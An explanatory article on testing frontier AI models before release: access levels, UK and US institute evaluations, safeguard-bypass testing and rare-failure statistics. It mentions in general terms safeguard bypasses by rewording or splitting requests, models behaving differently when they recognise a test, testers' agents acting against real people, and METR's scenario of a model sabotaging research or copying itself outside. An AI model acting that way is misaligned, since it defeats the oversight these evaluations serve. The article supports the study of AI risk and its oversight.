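# Testing AI models before release: why companies, governments and the public learn different things at different times

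## What testing before release measures, and who sees the results

Pre-release evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer offers it to the public. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Testers look for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and for weaknesses in the safeguards against their misuse. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Since 2023 they have also given a few outside testers access, usually for days or weeks and by voluntary agreement.

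The best-known government testers are British and American. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the science and technology ministry, dates from 2023. Its task is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026, but it did most of its known work as CAISI. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, also has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. It wants access to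 all AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both government and the developer. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and the security company Irregular tests hacking ability.

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

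A capability test measures what a model can do when little or nothing restricts it. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published the results of one such test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with endpoint protection and no planted route of attack. Each model had a computer on the network but no login credentials for the company's systems, and had to recover the administrator's password hash for the research division. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

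UK AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards disabled. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has them. The result therefore does not show whether an ordinary customer could use the model to attack a company. It also does not establish what the model without safeguards would do to a real company, because the simulated network had no human defenders and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. UK AISI still treats the result as a minimum. Better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could raise the score.

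A safeguard test uses the version of the model that customers will use. Testers try to get it to help with requests it should refuse, by rewording them, splitting them into harmless-looking parts, or attacking the filters that scan questions and answers. They report how many bypasses they found, how much work each took, and how widely each applies.

Neither result can replace the other. A model may refuse a task it could do well, so a developer that tests only the guarded version can mistake good filters for low capability. The error becomes apparent when somebody finds a bypass. A high capability score doesn't show whether outsiders can use the capability, but it does show how important the safeguards are. Weak filters do little damage on a model with low capability, but a single reliable bypass may matter a great deal if the model can break into a defended network. Filters on the public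 product also don't protect against someone who steals the model itself.

For this reason AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay from the institute's first year, asks developers for both the version they intend to release and a "helpful only" version that has not been trained to refuse. It also asks for a way to turn off the other safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the institute's later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which combined hacking tests with an assessment of the safeguards. The two results together still do not certify that a model is safe, because the institute judged the science too new for that and a short test has statistical limits.

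### Who can examine a model at each stage of its life

Only the developer sees a model while it is in training. Its engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments, and can test each one. UK AISI has suggested that outsiders should also test a model in training whenever it outperforms the best existing systems. It has also considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" that resembles the final model. That would give testers more time, but nobody has settled how closely the proxy must resemble the final model for the results to apply to it.

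Staff can use a finished or half-finished model long before customers see it, and outsiders have little view of this stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can do harm without any public release, and therefore calls for auditors to examine the whole company as well as its products. UK AISI took a similar position in October 2026, when its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". US agencies have since asked developers to tell the government about incidents during training and evaluation, but only as one of ten voluntary practices (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

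**Outside testing.** Before release, the developer gives chosen evaluators a version of the model, often a checkpoint that differs from the one it will release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The testers' capacity also limits this testing. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own agents acted against real people during a hacking test, and it could resume most of its work only around the start of October 2026, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

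Some models go first, or only, to selected organisations, often called trusted partners. Developers no longer always choose these partners themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Partners can also get a model before government testers do. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations but not to UK AISI.

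After public release, anyone can question the model, and the developer usually publishes a system card, its own account of the tests. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessment relies on these public products and documents. Outsiders have to test the model with its safeguards in place, often with a limit on the number of requests, which makes it hard to tell how capable the underlying model is.

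After release, a developer may connect the model to web search, let customers train it further or change its filters. Other people may also build agent programs or find ways around its safeguards that bring out abilities no tester saw. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. CAISI's agreements allow testing after release, but only the developer sees every change as it happens.

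### Three levels of evaluator access

An outside tester's report is hard to interpret without knowing what the tester could do with the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for describing this, each combining access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

Access Level 1 (AL1) is "black-box" access, meaning the evaluator can send requests and read the answers but cannot look inside the model. The evaluator still gets more than a customer does, including checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's written reasoning and the ability to turn the filters on and off. The developer also provides basic information, such as which topics it kept out of the training data, and states whether its internal tests agree with the evaluator's. The evaluator has at least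 20 business days. It can report any dangerous behaviour it finds and offer basic assurance that there are no obvious problems. A clean result is only weak evidence that there are no less obvious ones, because it depends heavily on which prompts and tools the evaluator tried.

AL2, or "grey-box" access, adds a partial view of the system's inner workings. The evaluator can train the model further on data it chooses, which may bring out abilities that prompting alone does not reach. It can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text instead of estimating them from many repeated answers. It also sees how the safety filters score each request and gets a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. This access lets the evaluator give a more reliable upper estimate of the model's capability and identify where the safeguards are weak.

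AL3, or "white-box" access, gives an evaluator full access to the model. The evaluator can inspect and change the values computed inside it, train it towards any objective and test the filters separately. The developer also provides full internal reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and gives the evaluator more than 20 business days. An evaluator could then check the company's safety claims against the underlying records and search for abilities that the model hides during testing. These benefits are partly a forecast, because the evidence for white-box methods comes from openly available models, and Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has tried them on a closed one.

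The paper matches the three levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though it acknowledges that the code is open to other readings. It treats AL1 as the least a signatory should provide. Companies have often provided less. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have given filter scores and details of safeguard design to UK AISI and CAISI, which is more than AL1 requires. A single evaluation can therefore reach AL2 in one respect and fall short of AL1 in another. According to the paper, extra access in one respect probably doesn't make up for a shortage in another, since an evaluator with five days can make little use of extensive technical documents.

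Developers have reasons to limit access, because the probabilities that make a test more precise can also reveal a model's size and design, and a leaked list of working bypasses would be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, on-site document rooms and confidentiality agreements can manage most of these risks, and they call AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today.

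### Who sees what, and when

The table gives the usual position in late 2026. Individual agreements vary, and most of them are confidential.

| Party | What it usually sees | When | May it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every version, the training data, all internal results, the safeguard design and records of use | From the start of training | Yes, and it decides most of what goes into the system card |
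| CAISI and US security agencies | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed, sometimes in classified settings | Before release and after; some models never reach the public | CAISI used to publish reports but has stopped |
| UK AISI | Pre-release versions from developers that agree, with and without safeguards | Usually before release; for some US models, only after a US review | Yes, often after the model is on sale |
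| Third-party evaluators | Mostly black-box access and limited information | Days or weeks before release, or afterwards on the public product | As the contract allows |
| Trusted partners | A working model for their own use, without the full test results | Before the public, or instead of it | No general rule; the terms of access decide |
| Other governments | The public product, plus whatever a developer or an ally passes on | Usually at release or later | Yes, for what they find themselves |
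| The public | The guarded product, the system card and published test reports | At release or later | Yes, but without the means to check most claims |

UK AISI's access to unreleased models became less secure in September 2026, when the US government asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the agency until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

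A right to publish also means less if someone else controls the access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* did report publicly that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the hardest. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, under contracts that outsiders rarely see. A company can also stop using an evaluator. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office has declined to hand over key documents about the voluntary testing framework itself.

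The Zero Energy result reached the government before the public, even though the tester published it. UK AISI examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI then released the model with stricter safeguards on hacking requests. The Prime Minister received the findings before a speech on a Monday, and the public read them the next day, about two weeks after the model's release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A business deciding during those two weeks whether its network was safe lacked the best available evidence.

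### What agencies know that developers do not

The developer knows the model better than government agencies do, but the agencies know more about weapons, hostile groups and the steps at which real attacks tend to fail.

A test score has to be turned into a judgement about risk. If a model answers most of a set of expert chemistry questions, it brings a weapon closer only if the answers supply something a would-be attacker lacks. UK AISI observes that a detailed analysis of this kind often needs highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. Government testers can build such information into their evaluations. In the US, CAISI draws on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government, and CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified settings. The level of cyber capability at which a model comes under Executive Order 14409, the 2026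 order on government testing, is also classified.

Each side therefore needs information from the other. UK AISI asks for technical discussions with the engineers who know a model best, and for the company's internal results so it can calibrate its own. The engineers need to know which of their model's abilities are dangerous in practice. Both sides also withhold information. UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, because a company that knew the questions could prepare a model for them, deliberately or not. The institute was also still working out how to tell developers about findings that touch on national security. A company may learn that an answer worried the institute without learning why, which makes the fault harder to fix and the institute's judgement harder to dispute.

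Independent researchers have neither the developer's records nor the agencies' intelligence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information, and recommended legal protection for third-party evaluators and whistleblowers as one way to supply it.

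## 2023 to 2025: voluntary government access and shorter tests

Governments first gained access to unreleased models through informal promises. In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed that a new government task force could test his company's latest models for dangers before release. No other country had such an agreement, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). About six months later Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI.

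In June 2023 Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". His officials had not yet worked out what form this access would take. The companies might hand over each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that officials could run it on secure government computers and test it with classified material. Or they might give officials only a link to a model on the company's own machines, where company staff could watch the tests.

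The government asked the companies for their models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and other governments would have asked for the same if they had agreed. Officials dropped the request once they saw that a chat interface was enough for the tests they wanted to run, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They concluded that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more than pressing them, since the institute could test nothing without the companies' consent.

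The companies and the institute did compromise on monitoring the tests. The companies agreed not to log the institute's work on their servers and did not require individual testers to identify themselves.

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their public release, one of which was Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME was the first to report that test, and two people with knowledge of it told the magazine that it found no significant new risks. The institute often kept its results private, as well as whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

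In the United States, leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that year led to the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025. The institute had no formal agreement with any developer until the summer of 2024.

### The US agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*, the institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also do joint research with the companies on how to measure and reduce risks, and it planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

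These agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. NIST did not announce any power to delay a release, any minimum testing period or any duty to publish results. A company could release its model despite a finding it disliked, or leave the arrangement altogether.

Lawmakers were pressing for stricter rules at the time, including a contested California bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so voluntary access remained the main route. A month later, the Biden administration gave the US institute a clearer mandate in a national security memorandum, directing it to test new frontier models and work with the NSA on classified evaluations.

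The government had rescinded Biden's executive order by the time Bommasani and colleagues published their report in June 2025. Testing continued, because it depended on the companies' consent, not on the order. Testing remained voluntary in Britain too, which is why Anthropic could withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in 2026.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes had begun to share results before the US agreements. In June 2024 UK AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed its findings to the US institute. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the British testers had probably received only shallow access. It inferred this because Anthropic had described its techniques for getting round refusals as internal and had not mentioned deeper access, which the post assumed it would have done.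 The worry was reasonable, since a test with shallow access can miss abilities that users later bring out.

In the autumn the institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They published detailed reports on both.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of testing | Before release; exact dates not given | Before release; exact dates not given |
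| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Institutes' report | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Time from release to report | 28 days | 13 days |
| Areas tested | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |

In both exercises, each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpretation. For o1, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute by reading records of the hacking attempts and judging how realistic the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped it with biology.

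Much of the testing treated the model as an agent, using software that let it act on a computer. The software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, the model proposed an action, and the software carried it out in an isolated environment and returned the result. This loop continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the full tests, staff tried the set-up on separate practice tasks and fixed faults that were holding the model back. The technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explains that this preparation imitates how users gradually learn to get good work out of a model after release.

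The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In each evaluation, the institutes compared the new model with several already public ones.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
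| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

These figures are out of date. UK AISI's tests of late 2026 measure whether a model can take over a defended company network, whereas the apprentice-level tasks of 2024 required the skills of someone with one to three years in the profession. The exercises are still worth studying because they are unusually well documented and the institutes were frank about how little could be concluded from the numbers.

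In the US hacking tests, a model passed a challenge if it found the hidden answer in at least one of ten attempts, a measure known as Pass@10. This measure suits an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. Each of the 40 challenges was worth 2.5 percentage points, so the upgraded Claude trailed the best comparison model by one challenge, and o1 led by four. The technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives a standard error of 8 points for o1's score and 7.6 for its nearest rival's, so the ranges overlap. The firmer finding is that o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, and three more in cryptography that none of them had.

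The British results are harder to interpret. UK AISI's suite had 47 challenges. Its staff and outside specialists had written 32 of them privately, partly to keep the answers out of models' training data. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it required, from none to that of a well-resourced state. Most required only the skill of a technical non-expert or an apprentice. Just two reached expert level and none went higher, so the suite could not have detected the most serious capabilities even if o1 had them. UK AISI also ran no automated test of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access.

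The o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46% in one passage but 36% in the detailed results. NIST also published the 36% figure.

A larger doubt arises because the upgraded Claude scored differently in the two exercises. On UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, it scored 36% in the first exercise and 46% in the second, where it was one of the comparison models. On the US test of machine-learning work, it scored 57% in the first exercise, but no comparison model scored above 49% in the second. Differences between the pre-release and released versions, or changes in the software around the models, may explain part of this, but NIST gave no reason. The scores depend heavily on circumstances other than the model's ability, so comparing the two sets of results is not a reliable way to measure progress over those weeks.

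#### Faults in the version of o1 under test

The testers received an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. When they ran the tests and found that some problems remained, they ran everything again. They warned that a version better suited to tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions. UK AISI also said it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

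Both institutes also spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

#### Biology and safeguards

UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models. The US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The upgraded Claude scored significantly below human experts in every category tested except reading data tables. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, however, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. O1 also improved with such tools. Testing the models without them would have understated what the models could do for a well-equipped user.

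Only the Claude exercise included a test of safeguards. The US institute tried bypasses that were already public, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have refused. UK AISI added its own bypasses and found that testers could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other models, and that a developer may have protections beyond those in the model itself. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy was more critical, describing the biology and safeguard results as "significant shortcomings".

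Claude did worse than the human experts on most of the biology questions, so releasing it could have been reasonable even with weak safeguards. But the institutes gave no opinion on its release. They said in both reports that nobody should take the results as a sign of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

Anthropic and OpenAI received the initial findings before they released the models, but the public had to wait. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* said that the two institutes and METR had tested the model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) also acknowledged the government tests but said that they were "not included in this report". A customer who read either document on release day knew that testing had taken place but could not know what it had found. NIST later published the findings without saying whether the companies had changed anything in response,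 so outsiders could not tell what the tests had achieved.

### How long a proper test takes

Neither institute said how many days it had with Claude or o1, only that access lasted for "a limited period". AISI has been more specific about how much time it needs. In its first year, it planned its work in tiers, so that a worrying result in a quick test would lead to a slower, more thorough one.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
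|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to bring out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies of how much the model helps real people | Several weeks |

The institute described these tiers as an ideal it had not yet reached. It also didn't know how well a light test can substitute for a thorough one, which matters if testing stops after a reassuring result at the first stage.

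To save time, AISI prepares before a model arrives. Staff write and review the experiments, decide how to score the answers and outline the report. They can then use the test window to run the experiments and adjust prompts and tools to the new model. Preparing also makes it harder for testers to choose a flattering or alarming measure after seeing the results. But some work remains slow, because experts need time to explore how a model behaves and studies with human volunteers need careful design and analysis.

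By this standard, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, who had a week or less, had time to run a set of automated tests but probably not to check the results carefully. They may have needed less time if they had already worked with similar models. The institutes gave no dates for their 2024 tests, so readers can't tell from their reports how much shorter the 2025 testing period was. The contrast with developers is clearer, because the models behind the best-known products are used inside the company for months before release, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers.

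Outside testers get more time when they can test an earlier version of a model. But the o1 testers spent part of their time working around that version's faults, and they could not say how well the released version would have done.

### What companies disclosed about their own tests

Little government testing was public, so most people had to rely on what developers published. In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues examined those documents in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* to see whether each company had tested its model both with and without safeguards. They found that companies rarely reported both.

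| Developer and models | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version passed set thresholds | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear which version it tested for weapons risks | Unclear |
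| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | Not reported | A brief test of refusals |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI did best, comparing the two versions and describing its methods. But the same o1 document left out the government results, so a company can be open about its own tests and still leave readers without an independent check on them.

The other entries show how hard it was to compare companies. Anthropic did not define "low-refusal", so readers couldn't tell how often that version still declined to answer, or how much those refusals had lowered its score. Meta described its work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks in one sentence, saying it had found no meaningful help for malicious users. Google reported only on the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, although customers could train the model further on data of their choice. Bowen and colleagues considered it trivial to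 remove the safeguards this way.

Outside evaluators did not fill the gap, because they too worked mostly with models that had their safeguards on. Bowen and colleagues suspected that these evaluators could not get models without safeguards. The o1 exercise was a partial exception, since the version tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. But such a model may still refuse many requests, and evaluators can't use its results to judge how well the finished safeguards work.

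To show why both measurements matter, the researchers ran a small test. They estimated each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry with about 400 multiple-choice questions, worded innocently enough that models almost never refused to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied with those.

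O1 and GPT-4o scored similarly on knowledge, answering 70% to 75% of questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but scored lower on knowledge, at 55% and 45%. Distinguishing o1 from both GPT-4o and Gemini therefore required testing both knowledge and refusals.

How a company should respond to such results depends on how much dangerous knowledge it will accept in a model. If 60% correct is too much, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 was acceptable behind a controlled service as long as nobody stole the model. If the limit is 80%, all four models were acceptable. Bowen and colleagues did not present their results as a verdict on any of these models, and 39 questions would be weak evidence for one.

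A serious objection to asking for both kinds of test is that a company needs only one convincing reason to think a model is safe. If the model can't do anything dangerous without safeguards, its refusals hardly matter, and its hidden knowledge does little harm as long as the safeguards hold. Bowen and colleagues replied that evaluations should also help people prepare for the next model. Refusal tests on a weak model show whether the safeguards would be ready for a stronger one, and capability tests help people plan for the worst case. This is a persuasive reason for governments to want both results, but a weaker reason for a company to pay for them, since much of the benefit goes to others.

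The researchers accepted that full publication could be dangerous. At a minimum, they wanted companies to state publicly whether a model had crossed a set threshold, as Anthropic did, and to give the details confidentially to a government institute, which would publish a summary. They also wanted the law to require companies to give such institutes the model without its safeguards, which the 2024 agreements did not require.

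### Harm before public release

All of these arrangements treat public release as the moment of danger. METR had run tests on that basis itself, but in January 2025 it argued that this was too narrow. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares testing before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests work because such products mainly endanger the people who buy them, whereas a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still on the developer's computers.

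METR described several ways a model could cause harm before release. Thieves could steal the weights, or employees could misuse the model for their own ends. The model itself might pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside machines. A test in the last weeks before release comes too late to prevent earlier harm, and it does little to prevent theft at any stage.

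METR also argued that training a model is harder to undo than releasing one. A company can cut off outside users by withdrawing a model from its public service, but the weights can be stolen for as long as the company keeps them, even if it never releases the model.

METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before most of their staff start using a model, and try to forecast what the next model will be able to do. It also wanted stronger security, closer monitoring of use inside the company, and public rules on how developers decide to build and use more powerful models. Developers would not have to announce every capability immediately. METR compared this to the handling of software flaws, which researchers commonly report privately before making them public, and conceded that secrecy about a model gives some protection.

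There are still good reasons to keep release as a checkpoint. METR itself called testing before release "likely a necessary measure", because it can prevent outsiders from using a model for cybercrime or spreading knowledge of mass-casualty weapons. In AISI's view, release sharply increases exposure to risk. A model that only a few hundred employees could use may have millions of users within days of release, some of them malicious, and the company cannot vet them as it vets its staff. A developer and a government can also agree on a release date in advance, whereas "widespread internal use" can begin gradually, and an outside agency might not learn that it had begun.

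The debate over models kept inside companies intensified during 2025. AI Frontiers opened its August commentary with an example from that summer. OpenAI had released GPT-5 after extensive internal testing, but it also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, which it did not expect to release for months. Outsiders who judged the state of the art by GPT-5 therefore had an outdated view.

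Companies have sound reasons to hold a model back, such as safety testing. AI Frontiers gave a stronger commercial reason, which is that a company may prefer not to sell competitors a model that speeds up its own research and engineering. Google was already using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. If the incentive to withhold models grows, the most capable ones could be the last to reach the public, or never reach it. A government whose access depends on a planned release would then see fewer of the most advanced models as the technology improved.

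Some of the evidence about security was weaker than the argument it supported. AI Frontiers cited a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and a US government employee who accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Both incidents show poor protection of sensitive systems, but the commentary does not report that anyone copied a model's weights in either case. It also cited more direct evidence of how far a leading developer still had to go. Google had aligned the security of Gemini 2.5 with the second of five levels devised by the research organisation RAND, where the fifth is meant to withstand the most capable attackers in the world.

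The delay before release can benefit the public if the right people know about the model in advance. A commentary in AI Frontiers called this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which security companies could use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had access to anything similar. Developers gave selected partners such a head start in 2026. The commentary also proposed that CAISI extend its voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development, and that the government require companies to report on their most capable internal models.

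Earlier tests would catch some of the dangers that METR described, but their results would be harder to interpret because the models would be even less finished than the version of o1 that testers received with faulty tools. A company that is not about to release a model also has little to gain from giving a government access, so voluntary access is least dependable for the models that outsiders know least about.

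## What a short test can miss

Even an evaluator with good access to an unreleased model can try only a limited number of things before testing ends. If the model completes a task, it can do that task at least some of the time, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or it may succeed only once in many attempts. The testers may have used the wrong prompts or tools, or the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and only weak evidence that it can't or won't do something.

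### Rare behaviour and the size of the test

Suppose testers run a model n times, looking for one kind of harmful behaviour, and never see it. If the behaviour appears in each run with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally treat a rate as ruled out if it would give n clean runs less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives an upper bound on the rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for more than about 30 runs.

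| Runs in which the behaviour never appeared | 95% upper bound on its rate | Cases in a million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assembling evidence on the harms of medical treatments, warns that a treatment may have adverse effects even if none appeared in a trial. It advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply when testers report finding nothing alarming in an AI model.

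A behaviour that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 sessions has only a 9.5% chance of appearing at least once in a test of 1,000 sessions (1 − 0.9999^1,000). If the public then used the model for a million sessions, the behaviour would appear about 100 times. Testers would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Finding nothing in 1,000 sessions would correctly suggest that the rate is no higher than 3 in 1,000, but the testers would be wrong to report that the model never does this.

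The same arithmetic applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra took over UK AISI's simulated Zero Energy network in all 12 attempts, which supports a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Twelve runs are enough to show that a model has an ability, but far too few to rule out a rare failure.

These bounds assume that the runs are independent. Runs often aren't, because testers write a limited number of scenarios and run each many times. If 1,000 sessions consist of 20 scenarios with 50 small variations each, testers may learn little more about the model's behaviour in new situations than they would from 20 sessions. The upper bound for 20 runs is 14%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000.

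The bounds also assume that the public will use the model much as the testers did. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule can be applied separately to groups of patients, such as those of a certain age. Similarly, if only 50 of the 1,000 test sessions were in Arabic and none of them failed, the failure rate among Arabic speakers could still be about 6%. Attackers use the model even less like the testers did, since they search for weak points and share what works. Once people share a bypass, such as the one found in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a failure that was very rare in ordinary use can become easy to produce.

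#### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

Testers can learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that each query produces harmful behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, noting that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A query that the model refuses 199 times out of 200 has a failure probability of 0.5%, but it will usually look safe to a tester who sends it once.

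Small failure probabilities add up over many queries. If n queries have failure probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With 10,000 queries that each fail 1 time in 10,000, that chance is 63%. The few queries most likely to fail often account for most of the risk, so the researchers tried to predict the highest failure probability in a much larger set of queries.

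One forecasting method takes the ten riskiest queries in a test and converts the probability p that each produces an unwanted response into a score, −log(−log p). When n is large, the highest score among n queries rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. Testers who have tried only 1,000 queries can extend that line to estimate how risky the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000 would be.

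The researchers checked this on Claude models with questions about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of worst-query risk, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A tenfold error is large, but such a forecast is still more useful than a clean test result with no estimate.

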